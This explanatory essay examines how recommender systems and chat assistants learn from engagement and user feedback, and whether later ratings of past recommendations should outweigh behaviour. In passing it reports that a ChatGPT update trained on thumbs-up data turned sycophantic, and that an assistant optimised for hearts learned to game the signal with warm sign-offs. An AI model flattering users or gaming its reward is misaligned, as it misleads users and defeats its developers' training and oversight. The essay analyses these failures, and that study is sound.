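# User ratings of past recommendations as a training signal for AI systems, and their limits

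## How recommender systems learn from their users

A recommender system is software that chooses which items or actions to present to a person. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) gives the Facebook News Feed, Google News and the YouTube homepage as familiar examples. AI assistants that give advice or act for a user are also recommender systems in a broad sense, because they pick one reply or action from many possible ones.

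Most recommender systems learn from engagement, meaning what a person does with an item in the moment, such as clicking, watching, liking or sharing. Some proposals would also have users, or guardians such as parents acting for them, look back at what the system recommended and rate it, and would give those ratings more weight than engagement.

### One post's path through a feed

X, the social network formerly called Twitter, has published code for its "For You" feed, with notes on how it works (X, 2026). Readers can use them to trace how a post about bicycle repair might reach someone who does not follow its author.

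The software first fetches the person's recent engagement and the list of accounts they follow. Then it gathers candidates, the posts that might be worth showing. Some are recent posts from followed accounts. Others, like the bicycle post, come from a search across the whole service. One model turns the person's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for every post, and the search picks the posts whose numbers best match the person's. This first selection has to use little computation because the pool is so large. At YouTube, according to Google's *Recommendation systems overview*, it reduces billions of videos to hundreds or thousands. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the person has already seen and posts by authors the person has blocked.

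The remaining posts go to a ranking model, which estimates the probability of fifteen different reactions to each one. The list includes liking, replying, reposting, clicking, lingering and following the author. It also includes pressing "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting. A formula combines the estimates into one number:

score = Σ (weight of reaction × probability of reaction)

Likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. The choice of weights can change which post ranks first, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a like is worth 1, a reply 10 and a report −100. If the bicycle post has a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.05% chance of a report, it scores 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.15. An angry political post with chances of 4%, 3% and 0.1% scores 0.04 + 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.24 and ranks first, although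 this person is less likely to like it and twice as likely to report it. If the company lowers the value of a reply to 2 and the person's chances of responding stay the same, the bicycle post scores 0.07 and ranks above the political post, which scores 0.

After scoring, X's software lowers the scores of authors who would otherwise appear repeatedly, sorts the posts, takes the top ones and runs a last check for spam, violence and deleted posts. Other large services work in much the same way. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) divides the usual process into moderation, candidate generation, ranking and re-ranking. Some newer designs replace this chain with a single model, though the one described in *Gryphon-v2* (2026) still combines its predictions with fixed weights.

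Recommender systems use what people do after seeing a recommendation as training data. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava et al., 2026) describes how this works at LinkedIn, which has 1.2 billion members. Each post a member sees can become a training example, labelled by whether the member lingered past a set time, liked, commented or shared. The engineers keep a random tenth of the posts that drew no click. LinkedIn trained its earlier ranking model on three weeks of this data and then updated it every day. The newer model's input includes up to 1,000 of the posts most recently shown to a member and the member's response to each. In randomised comparisons with the old model, it raised time spent by 2.10% and likes, comments and reshares by 3.52%, which are the key measures LinkedIn uses to judge its feed. Engagement is therefore the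 model's input, its prediction target and the company's test of whether a new model is better, and nothing in the process the paper describes requires members to say whether a post was worth reading.

### Behavioural and deliberate signals

Researchers usually sort evidence about what people want into implicit (behavioural) and explicit (deliberate) feedback. With implicit feedback, a system infers a preference from behaviour such as viewing, selecting, saving or forwarding, the examples given in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (Li, Kuo and colleagues, 2025). With explicit feedback, the person states the preference by giving a star rating, answering a survey question or tapping "Not interested", for example.

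The like button is hard to classify as either a deliberate signal or behaviour. Pressing it is a deliberate act, but Li and colleagues count likes as behaviour. There is good reason to do the same, because someone who likes a friend's holiday photo is usually communicating with the friend rather than giving feedback to the ranking model. A thumbs-up under a chatbot's reply isn't addressed to another person, so it is a clearer case of a deliberate signal.

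People also use their behaviour to signal what they want to see. Li and colleagues interviewed 34 active users of platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, two Chinese apps with heavily personalised feeds, and found that many skipped posts quickly, or clicked on posts they cared about, to steer what came next. Training logs do not distinguish these deliberate clicks from idle ones.

Deliberate signals take effort, and few people give them. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of the messages from Meta's chatbot receive a heart, which takes one long press and a tap. The people who do give deliberate signals tend to be more expressive, so their answers may not represent those of other users. These signals are also not always carefully considered. For example, a user who gives a recipe a thumbs-up usually hasn't cooked it yet.

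### From star ratings to behaviour

Early recommender research relied on signals that users gave deliberately, such as ratings. The economist Tom Cunningham notes in *Ranking by Engagement* (2023) that the standard example in an influential 2005 survey of the field was to predict how a person would rate films and then recommend the ones with the highest predicted rating. Netflix made the problem famous with the Netflix Prize, a public contest to better predict its members' star ratings. The contest ended in 2009.

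By 2016, large services were collecting data on what users did, which was more abundant than their ratings. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes a system that learned chiefly from what people watched. According to Sodhani's (2021) summary of the paper, explicit signals were very sparse, so the engineers had to model satisfaction from noisy behaviour.

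Kuaishou, a Chinese video service, trains its recommender on about 18 billion samples a day, according to its own team's *OneRec Technical Report* (2025). Every video that starts to play yields a playing time, whether or not the viewer presses anything, and the follow-up *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) calls playing time the densest signal available. It arrives within seconds or minutes, soon enough to affect what the system shows next. Behavioural data also suit the companies' goals. Platforms care about engagement mainly as a means to retention, meaning whether a person comes back to the service later, and Cunningham argues that they would give up some engagement for more retention.

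### Why a chat assistant has the same structure

The vocabulary for training chat assistants comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever scored well. The policy is the rule by which the system picks its next recommendation or action. A feed's policy uses a person's history to choose a list of posts, and an assistant's uses a conversation to produce a reply. The reward is the number that training tries to maximize. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model writes responses to a prompt, the developers' reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated ones more likely.

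No company can hire enough people to rate every attempt, so developers build a stand-in. They show annotators two replies to the same prompt and ask which is better. From many such choices they train a reward model, which predicts the rating that a reply would get. In the common version the reward model gives each reply a number r, and the numbers have to fit this rule:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

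If the reward model gives two replies equal scores, the predicted probability that an annotator prefers either one is 50%. If one reply scores 2 points higher, the predicted probability that an annotator prefers it is about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the annotators' choices. The developers then train the assistant to write replies that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

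Han and colleagues added user feedback to this procedure. They trained a model on a million examples from Meta's chatbot to estimate the probability that a user would give a reply a heart. Each example included the conversation so far, the reply, and whether the user had given it a heart. They then trained the assistant on that estimate alongside two ordinary reward models, with weights of 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety, and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 for hearts. In a live test, a weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% over the version with no weight on them, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%. Helpfulness scores fell in both cases, and fell further at the higher weight.

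Set beside X's feed, the parts match closely:

| | Feed trained on likes | Assistant trained on thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|
| What the system reads | The person's history | The conversation so far |
| What it chooses | Posts to show | A reply to give |
| What the log records | Like or no like | Thumbs-up or none |
| What a model predicts | Probability of a like | Probability of a thumbs-up |
| What the company sets | Weights on the various reactions | Weights on thumbs-up, helpfulness, safety |
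| Where the score acts | Usually at the moment of ranking | During training |

The last row shows the main difference, which is fading. Kuaishou's OneRec works like a chat model. A policy generates candidate videos for a user, a reward model scores them by the reactions it predicts, and reinforcement learning shifts the policy towards the better ones. Some chatbots, in turn, have been trained on the kinds of signals a feed might use. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta tuned its social chatbots for engagement, using models that predicted whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, send a heart, press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or write a comment. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the rewards for an April 2025 update of ChatGPT, which it withdrew within days because the model had become sycophantic, telling people what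 they like to hear.

### Goodhart's law

When a measure becomes a target, it tends to stop measuring what it used to. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, and clickbait is the standard example in recommender systems. A click is decent evidence that an item interested someone, as long as nobody ranks items by clicks. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) recount in *What are you optimizing for?* that early recommenders did rank by clicks, and so rewarded attention-grabbing titles regardless of the content.

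In a simple model by Cunningham, honest publishers pick the most clickable true headline, while dishonest publishers pick the most clickable headline whether or not it is true. False headlines are therefore overrepresented at the top of a ranking by clicks, even if every reader would prefer the truth. Readers learn some scepticism, but they keep clicking because an intriguing headline might be true.

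Services responded with measures that are harder to game. In 2012 YouTube switched from clicks to watch time, and Cunningham reports that clicks fell at first while retention rose in the long run. Yahoo and Facebook used how long readers spent on a page before returning. Later, Facebook and others trained models to recognise clickbait from examples labelled by people. These changes were improvements, but Stray and colleagues warn that moving from clicks to time in the app may reduce clickbait and increase addiction. Training on click data alone still leads to clickbait, according to *HGenPush* (2026), which describes a system for choosing push notifications. That system instead rewards what users do in the session after the click, which is a better measure but still a measure of behaviour.

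Training a system with a reward model can go wrong in two ways. First, the reward model may mispredict users' behaviour. Replies from the twelfth version of Nie and colleagues' chatbot won 70.7% of the reward model's comparisons, but real engagement fell. Second, the prediction may be right but the behaviour may be a poor guide to what users value. Users often give hearts when a conversation ends warmly, and when Han and colleagues optimised strongly for hearts, their assistant began signing off with "Bye! Sending Love!" The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* recommends using real reactions as the reward to avoid reward hacking, where a system finds ways to score well without doing well. This removes the reward model's prediction errors, but viewers may still watch a video to the end and regret it.

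Only the viewer can report that wish, and usually only afterwards. Stray and colleagues suggest showing people a summary of the past month's recommendations, giving them time to reflect, and asking them to rate how well the recommendations matched their goals. OpenAI moved in a similar direction after its failed update, admitting in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promising to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. But enough clicks can still outweigh a heavily weighted rating. A stronger proposal is to let the rating prevail whenever the two disagree. How would that rule change what a system learns and then recommends?

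## What a rating of past recommendations is, and what precedence means

Proposals differ on what counts as a rating and on how strictly ratings take precedence. A small change in either can alter which item a system puts first.

### Five choices behind a rating

A retrospective rating is a person's judgement of a past recommendation or action, given after they have had time to experience its effects. Suppose that on Monday a feed shows someone a video about repairing bicycle brakes. They watch it to the end, do the repair on Wednesday and ride to work for the rest of the week. On Saturday the service asks them whether the video was worth their time. By then they know whether the brakes work, which they couldn't have known when the video ended.

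Anyone who wants to collect such ratings has to decide who gives them. Usually it is the user, though it may be a guardian.

The designer must also decide what people rate. It could be one video, an evening's session, a whole month, or something an assistant did, such as booking a flight. Ratings of single items are the easiest to learn from, because the system knows which item earned the score. But some harms, including addiction and lost sleep, can occur "even if no particular item is objectionable", according to *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by an expert group that the Knight-Georgetown Institute convened. Someone could enjoy each of two hundred videos and still regret how they spent the month. A monthly rating would record that regret but wouldn't show which videos to leave out next time.

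The right delay before asking for a rating depends on the item. A viewer feels the effects of a late night by morning, while it may take years to find out whether an assistant recommended a good savings plan. A longer delay reveals more of the consequences, but people also forget more of what they saw.

Ratings may also depend on what information people have when they rate. They can answer from memory or with a record of what they watched and for how long. Someone who remembers watching for an occasional half-hour may answer differently on learning that the total was forty hours in a month.

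The last choice is what question to ask and what scale to use for the answer. A viewer might find a comedy clip worth five minutes even though it served none of their goals, so "Was it worth your time?" and "Did it match your goals?" can produce different scores for the same clip. If people only say which of two videos was better, as annotators do for a reward model, the system learns an order but not whether either video was any good. A rule that removes everything below a certain standard therefore needs an absolute scale, such as one to five stars.

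### Signals that look similar

People press like during or just after an item, often for a friend's sake. Answering a survey in the moment is more deliberate. Moehring and colleagues give "Is this item worth your time?" as an example of a question that services ask about single items. The same question could produce a retrospective rating if the service waited a week to ask it.

Marking a recommendation "Not interested" is a request to see less of something, often made before the person has opened it, whereas a retrospective rating is a judgement of something the person has tried. Someone who has just finished an excellent Spanish course might give it five stars and want no more Spanish courses. A system that treats every high rating as a request for more of the same will wrongly recommend more of them.

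A standing instruction, such as a blocked word or a request for less baseball, applies to future items of a given type. People can give such an instruction without having seen any item of that type.

Moehring and colleagues place signals on four scales: impulsive to deliberative, effortless to onerous, inferred to stated, and ambiguous to clear. They want services to rely more on signals that are deliberative, onerous, stated and clear. These scales are useful, but none of them concerns when a signal is given. A survey answer given as a video ends and one given a month later could score the same on all four, although only the later one can reflect what the video led to.

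### What the proposals ask for

The monthly summary that Stray and colleagues suggest would also cover people's usage patterns, and people could be asked how happy they were with the month instead of how well it matched their goals. Stray and colleagues write about optimising for such judgements but give no rule for when a person's judgement and behaviour disagree. They add that the technology industry has made some use of versions of the idea, under the name "the regret test".

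The regret test comes from Nir Eyal, a writer on product design. In *Ask a Behavioral Scientist*, Eyal proposes that companies ask a representative sample of people whether they would still take an action if they knew everything the designer knows, and leave the feature out if people would regret the action. This is rather different from rating past recommendations, because the test takes place before launch and concerns an action that people have only imagined. Eyal also suggests using the test for regular check-ins with existing users, which is much closer to what Stray and colleagues have in mind. Eyal, for example, deleted Facebook after regretting the time spent scrolling, and thinks the company should want to know about such people.

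Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a rough research note from an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes a feed that people would still be glad, weeks later, to have viewed. Users would rate content a few days after seeing it, and the system would occasionally interview them to learn their more considered views. It would also track what they are naturally drawn to, which items led them to others they found worthwhile, and when they would rather have done chores or taken a nap. Forethought wants these signals to balance one another, to guard against "naive optimization" of any one of them. This is the problem of Goodhart's law again, which applies to later ratings as much as to clicks.

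Forethought also warns that people may not know what they want from a feed, or may misjudge afterwards which items were useful. A good system needs a lot of data about users' long-term preferences, which people may not provide until the system is already good. Forethought suggests starting with users who want the product badly enough to put up with clumsy questions. Occasional in-depth interviews would then anchor a model that relies mostly on data that is easier to collect.

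The third proposal, Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025), relies less on users' retrospective judgments. It defines its goal as serving people's "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences", and it treats the controls and settings users choose as the most robust evidence of those preferences. Where such evidence is missing, the accounts a person follows may serve as an indicator. Surveys can also help, and services may use some users' answers to predict those of the rest. The institute uses regret mainly as a check, taking it as a sign that a service's design is failing users if many of them regret their time there or report a loss of self-control. It suggests that outsiders run these surveys. Stray belongs to the group that wrote *Better Feeds*, the source of this guidance, so the two proposals are not independent.

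At least one company already collects ratings that fit the definition. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* describes how the dating app Hinge uses a feature called "We Met" to ask users about the quality of their offline dates. Users are reporting on a person the app recommended, after meeting them. Pinterest, where people collect images and ideas, surveys its users about qualities such as "inspiration" and "relevance" and uses the answers to evaluate new models before launch.

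### Five rules of precedence

Precedence is a rule by which ratings prevail over other signals when the two disagree. Suppose a service has room for one video and three candidates. It predicts how many minutes the user will watch each one and how the user will rate it a week later, from 1 to 5:

| Video | Predicted minutes | Predicted later rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 2.8 |
| B | 6 | 4.1 |
| C | 4 | 4.2 |

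The numbers are invented. Minutes favour A and ratings favour C, and the choice between them depends on the rule:

| Rule | How the service uses ratings | First choice |
|---|---|---|
| Audit only | It ranks by minutes, and staff study the ratings afterwards | A |
| Weight | It adds minutes and ratings into one score | A or B, depending on the weight |
| Veto | It removes anything with a rating below 3, then ranks by minutes | B |
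| Target | It ranks by predicted rating and uses behaviour only to improve the prediction | C |
| Strict priority | It ranks by rating and uses minutes only to break ties | C |

When ratings are used only for audit, they have no effect on what this user sees today, and the service will keep recommending A until somebody changes the ranking. The ratings can still matter a good deal. Stray and colleagues describe how companies track a measure and prefer to launch changes that improve it, and Pinterest uses its surveys this way.

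For the weight, let the score be

score = minutes / 12 + w × (rating − 1) / 4

Both parts run from 0 to 1 here, and w sets how much ratings count. With w = 1, A comes first with 1.00 + 0.45 = 1.45, ahead of B at about 1.28 and C at about 1.13. With w = 2, B comes first with 2.05, ahead of C at about 1.93 and A at 1.90. One extra rating point is worth three minutes of viewing when w = 1 and six when w = 2. B overtakes A when w is about 1.5. C comes first only when w exceeds about 6.7, where a rating point is worth twenty minutes of viewing.

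Whatever the weight, a long enough predicted viewing time can outweigh the ratings. With w = 2, A would return to first place if its predicted viewing time rose from 12 minutes to 14, even though the user would think no better of it. A service that is good at finding videos people watch for a long time can keep overriding the ratings in this way.

A veto prevents that. A's rating is below 3, so A is excluded however many minutes it has. The veto doesn't affect the ranking of videos above that threshold, so a fourth video with a rating of 3.1 and 20 minutes would beat both B and C. The rule keeps out what people are likely to regret but doesn't steer them towards what they would value most. The ratings can be fairly coarse, because they only have to separate poor items from acceptable ones. Errors near the threshold still matter, since a prediction of 2.9 instead of 3.1 removes a video.

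When the rating is the target, the service uses behaviour only as evidence of what the rating would be. A long watch might point to a high rating for a lecture and a low one for a celebrity feud, and a model can learn the difference from people who have rated both. Under strict priority, the service also picks C, but minutes remain a separate goal that matters when ratings are equal. If B and C were both rated 4.2, the service would choose B under strict priority because of its two extra minutes, but would have no reason to prefer either if the rating were the target.

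C is rated only 0.1 higher than B, and by choosing it the service gives up a third of the viewing time it would have had from B. If the same person would rate the same video half a point higher on a better day, a gap of 0.1 may be only noise. Under strict priority, the service still chooses the higher-rated option, however small the gap.

An obvious fix is to treat ratings within 0.2 of each other as tied, which makes B the winner. However, this rule can leave no best choice if the service compares videos in pairs. Suppose three videos have ratings of 4.1, 4.25 and 4.4 and predicted times of 12, 8 and 4 minutes. The first beats the second because they tie on rating and the first has a longer predicted time. The second beats the third in the same way. But the third beats the first because its rating is 0.3 higher, so each video loses to one of the others. The service can avoid this problem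 by comparing every video with the highest-rated one. It then drops the video rated 4.1 and picks the one rated 4.25, which has a longer predicted time than the one rated 4.4.

Few of the proposals ask for strict precedence. Forethought proposes balancing sources, which amounts to weighting them. The Knight-Georgetown Institute uses regret surveys as an audit and allows predicted survey answers as a target. Moehring and colleagues come closest when they write, of the types of items that users ask to see or block, that "Platforms must honor those preferences." That rule covers standing instructions, which are easier to follow than ratings because they name what the user wants to see or block. A service that receives a two-star rating for a video has to work out what was wrong with it.

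### What happens when people press the buttons

Audits of feedback buttons give some idea of how services respond when a user's stated judgement conflicts with their behaviour. The buttons do not collect retrospective ratings, but they raise the same question of which signal should take precedence.

Fortune (2022) reported that YouTube's help pages told users there were "several ways to influence these recommendations". Mozilla's *Does this button work?* tested this claim that year. Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, recruited 22,722 volunteers who installed an extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube. Mozilla's *Quantitative study* describes the design. The extension randomly assigned the volunteers to groups. The button did nothing for one group, while for others it sent YouTube a dislike, a "Not interested", a "Don't recommend channel"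 or an instruction to delete the video from the person's watch history. Research assistants then judged whether later recommendations resembled the videos that volunteers had rejected.

"Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of these unwanted recommendations, deleting a video from the watch history prevented 29%, a dislike 12%, and "Not interested" 11%. Mozilla concedes that pressing a button once perhaps shouldn't suppress a whole topic forever, and that what people watched afterwards may have justified some of the recommendations.

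A second audit from the same period, *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023), had very different results. It used programs that posed as users. Each program watched 40 videos on one of four topics, such as the American political right, and then tried one method of removing that topic from its recommendations. Clicking "Not interested" worked best, removing on average 88% of the topic's recommendations from the homepage. None of the methods changed the recommendations beside a playing video much.

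The "Not interested" button prevented 11% of unwanted recommendations in Mozilla's study and removed 88% in the study by Liu and colleagues. The studies counted differently, since Mozilla looked for similar videos and Liu and colleagues looked for videos from a fixed list of channels. But the users' behaviour probably explains more of the gap. Liu and colleagues used programs that pressed the button repeatedly and never went back to the topic, while Mozilla's volunteers were people, who might reject one video about strange medical cases and watch another the following week. If so, the button works much better when the user's other behaviour agrees with it.

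Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested this more directly on TikTok. They built up accounts with a history of interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting, then copied them so that the copies differed only in what they did next. In a first test on cooking, accounts that kept watching had feeds with 30.5% cooking videos. The share fell to 16% for accounts that skipped cooking videos and to 4.75%, about what a new account would see, for accounts that pressed "Not interested". These last accounts watched each video before pressing the button, so TikTok received both a long watch and a rejection for the same video, and the rejection outweighed the watch.

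The effect didn't always last. In the main experiment, some accounts stopped rejecting their topic after 200 videos and began to watch it again. Kaplan and colleagues compared them with copies that continued as before. Among the accounts that had only skipped videos, the topic came back in all five cooking runs, four of the five fitness runs and two of the five betting runs. It also came back after "Not interested", but less often.

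It is hard to say whether TikTok should have behaved differently. Someone who returns to cooking videos after rejecting them has most likely changed their mind, and would be annoyed if the feed didn't adjust, but someone who returns to betting videos after a month of rejecting them may be having a relapse they will regret. The log looks the same in both cases. A rating some weeks later could distinguish them, if the person gave one.

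Many people never use the buttons. In a survey of 300 American adults by Liu and colleagues, 44% did not know that YouTube had a "Not interested" button. TikTok hides its version in the share menu or behind a long press. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) reports that only about 29% of users in a large sample from Kuaishou had given negative feedback on any video, although the average user had watched 7,417.

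### The feed controls of 2025 and 2026

Services have since added controls that go further than a button. Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution* (2026) describes tools on Threads, Instagram and TikTok that let people tell the system what they want. Threads, Meta's text-based network, launched "Dear Algo" in February 2026 to read requests that users posted publicly, and added a private version in June. *Наступний крок еволюції соціальних мереж* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian overview of the tools, reports that users can ask for more baseball or less stressful news and choose whether the request lasts one, three or seven days. Instagram's "Your Algorithm" lists the topics that shape a person's recommendations and lets the person adjust them. It started with short videos in December 2025 and reached the main feed in June 2026.

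The limits of these controls reflect the companies' choices. Bell (2026) pointed out in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* that Instagram's tool does not let people ask for more posts from the accounts they follow. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* that the additions Instagram tested later that month still left out some of users' biggest requests. By October, Houghton (2026) was advising music marketers in *Fans Now Control Their Feeds* on how to adapt now that Meta, TikTok and YouTube were handing control back to users. That description seems too strong for a request that lapses after a week.

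All of these are standing instructions that give people more influence over what comes next, which is often what people want. But someone who asks for less stressful news isn't rating last month's news, and someone who doesn't know what has been making them miserable won't know what to ask for. Ammon News also notes that the companies expect such controls to raise engagement, which may explain why they were willing to build them.

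### Who would pay for it

Advertising funds many of the largest feeds, and the longer people stay on a feed, the more ads it can show them. Moehring and colleagues add that engagement also produces data for targeting those ads. In the example above, moving from A to B halves the viewing time, and moving from A to C cuts it by two thirds. A company that adopted strict priority would knowingly give up that time.

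The Knight-Georgetown Institute found that companies often tie employees' performance measures to engagement, and that promotions or bonuses can depend on those measures. Surveys take more work than behavioural data, produce noisy answers, and interrupt people, so companies often use them to learn how users feel in general but seldom to choose what the feed shows. A change that leaves people more satisfied may at first reduce the time they spend each day and improve retention only months later, but most companies do not keep a comparison group for longer than a quarter. Moehring and colleagues propose requiring comparisons of at least twelve months, with public results and an independent audit.

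Engagement can reflect value to the user. In an interview with Tech Policy Press, Stray said that ranking by engagement is good for long-term retention, and that people who return to a product for months or years are probably getting something out of it. If so, a company can't count on improving retention by switching to ratings. But Moehring and colleagues cite experiments in which ranking by other values reduced engagement by only a low to moderate amount, so the loss may be smaller than companies fear.

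Forethought accepts that the incentives are challenging but doesn't think they are "fatal". It argues that people should prefer a feed they endorse, at least on reflection, which gives such a feed an advantage over its rivals. Developers could build add-ons that filter existing services, though the services might resist, or start new services and charge a subscription. If enough users left for feeds they found healthier, the large companies would have a reason to change too.

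In *The Surprising Power and Complexity of Aligned Recommendations*, Griffith thinks this underestimates the problem. Griffith once built a job site's recommendation page, which simply showed people the jobs that others with similar interests had viewed. It worked because employers paid for the site and wanted good matches as much as the applicants did. But the page drew so many people away from the site's paid search results that for a while it cost the company thousands of dollars a day. On a service funded by advertising, Griffith expects managers to notice the lost revenue and "balance" the ratings against engagement until the ratings have little effect.

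Griffith does not think subscriptions solve this, and dating apps are the main example. An app that finds someone a partner in three weeks earns three weeks of fees, while one that keeps offering people who are almost right can earn fees for years. The Knight-Georgetown Institute takes the opposite view, citing Hinge as a company whose subscriptions align its success with that of its users. Both views have some merit. An app that never finds anyone a partner will lose its customers, but among apps that work tolerably well, the fastest collects the least from each person. Hinge does ask its users how their dates went, but the harder test is how much weight it gives their answers when a good match would end two subscriptions.

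## The case for judging a recommendation afterwards

The argument for letting retrospective ratings prevail over behaviour has three premises:

1. What people choose in the moment often differs from what they later approve of.
2. The later judgement is better informed.
3. When the two disagree, a system should follow the better-informed one.

Ratings would add little to clicks if people nearly always approved of what they had clicked on, and waiting a week to collect them would be pointless if people knew no more by then. The last premise, that the later judgment should take priority over the earlier one, is about values as well as facts, because someone can know more than their earlier self without having the right to overrule them.

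### Choosing something and approving of it

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly eats almost a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that the host will move it. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right. A host who considers only how much people eat can't distinguish these cases. A platform that considers only how much people watch has the same problem, even if it makes no money from advertising and wants only to make its users happy.

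One model represents the user as two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of it. System 2 looks ahead and decides whether to open the app. Once the app is open, the person moves on to the next item without thinking whenever the current one appeals to System 1, so System 2 can choose to stop only when an item doesn't.

Four numbers describe a session. An item is worth v on average to System 2 while System 2 is still interested, and the same time spent elsewhere would be worth W. After each item, System 2 wants more with probability q. The probability that an item appeals to System 1 is p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the item's "moreishness".

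At first the person is getting what they came for. This part of the session lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each one is worth v − W more than doing something else. Then System 2 has had enough, but System 1 may keep going for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs the person W. Adding the two parts gives

net value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

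If the net value is negative, the person stays away and both numbers are zero. Suppose that v = 3 and W = 1:

| Content | q | p | Items per session | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Stays interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 16 |
| Harder to put down | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 4 |
| As hard to put down as the user will tolerate | 0.75 | 0.89 | 12 | 0 |
| Slightly harder still | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

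A service can double the length of a session from four items to eight with content that stays interesting for longer, which doubles the user's benefit, or with content that is harder to put down, which halves it. The session data look the same in both cases. If the service keeps making its content harder to put down, sessions grow to twelve items and the user gains nothing from visiting. If it goes slightly further, the user quits, and the company would see a steady rise in engagement followed by the sudden loss of one of its most active users.

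Kleinberg and colleagues don't think everything moreish is bad, since an item can appeal to both systems. They also show that engagement can mislead even when users aren't impulsive. Someone may keep watching a long series of instructional videos because they still haven't found what they came for, when one short video would have been enough.

The model shows how people's behaviour could differ from what they approve of, but not how often it does. Companies have seen signs of this difference in their own data. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". The remark appears in a review by Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, which grew out of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms.

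### What Twitter's users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, measured the gap on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension. It recorded the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had picked for each person, and hid the page while it did so. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, which were not ranked by the algorithm.

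Participants then read all the tweets in shuffled order. For each one, they said how it made them feel, what emotions its author was expressing, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than without it, but participants liked the algorithm's tweets only slightly better than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers vary, and researchers often call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.) For political tweets, participants preferred the recent ones by 0.18. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. They left readers feeling angrier, sadder and more anxious, but also a little happier.

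This is good evidence that behaviour and approval differ, though the difference is modest. By users' own answers, the algorithm did about as well as a plain list of recent tweets, and clearly worse only on politics, yet it kept people on the site for longer.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on people's answers. For each person, they scored roughly twenty tweets, giving a tweet 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the algorithm's, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile.

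However, the feed became less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side, and less hostile because people had rejected attacks on their own side. Attacks on their opponents were about as common as before. Following what people say they want could therefore leave them hearing less from those they disagree with. Choosing the less hostile of two tweets with the same score, instead of picking at random, seemed to help. Hostility fell a great deal, and the feed didn't tilt further towards the reader's own side.

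The simulation had only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of which the engagement algorithm had selected. With millions available, it might have found civil tweets from the other side that people were happy to read. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

A more important limit for retrospective ratings is that participants judged each tweet as they read it, and nobody asked them again a week later. The study therefore shows that what people do differs from what they say in the moment.

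Some of the gap may come from what feeds offer people, not only from weak self-control. *Compass* (2026) describes a tool that asks people to reflect on their preferences while they scroll and then adjusts the feed in the background. Content that matched what users of the tool wanted more of made up 49.3% of their feeds and 58.7% of their watch time. For people who had only a separate page of controls, the figures were 20.3% and 21.0%. Both groups watched the content they said they wanted slightly more than its share of the feed would predict. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young American adults, likewise attributes the gap partly to commercial incentives and to users' limited power to change their feeds.

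### What people learn afterwards

Waiting to rate a recommendation helps more when its quality is hard to judge at first. Cunningham points out that if people bought apples by their looks alone, shops would fill with beautiful apples that had no taste. Engagement works well enough as a signal for jokes and pictures, because people can judge most of their quality immediately. Faults in news, advice and products can take much longer to notice. The claim that later judgements are better informed is therefore more plausible for an assistant's advice than for a comedy clip.

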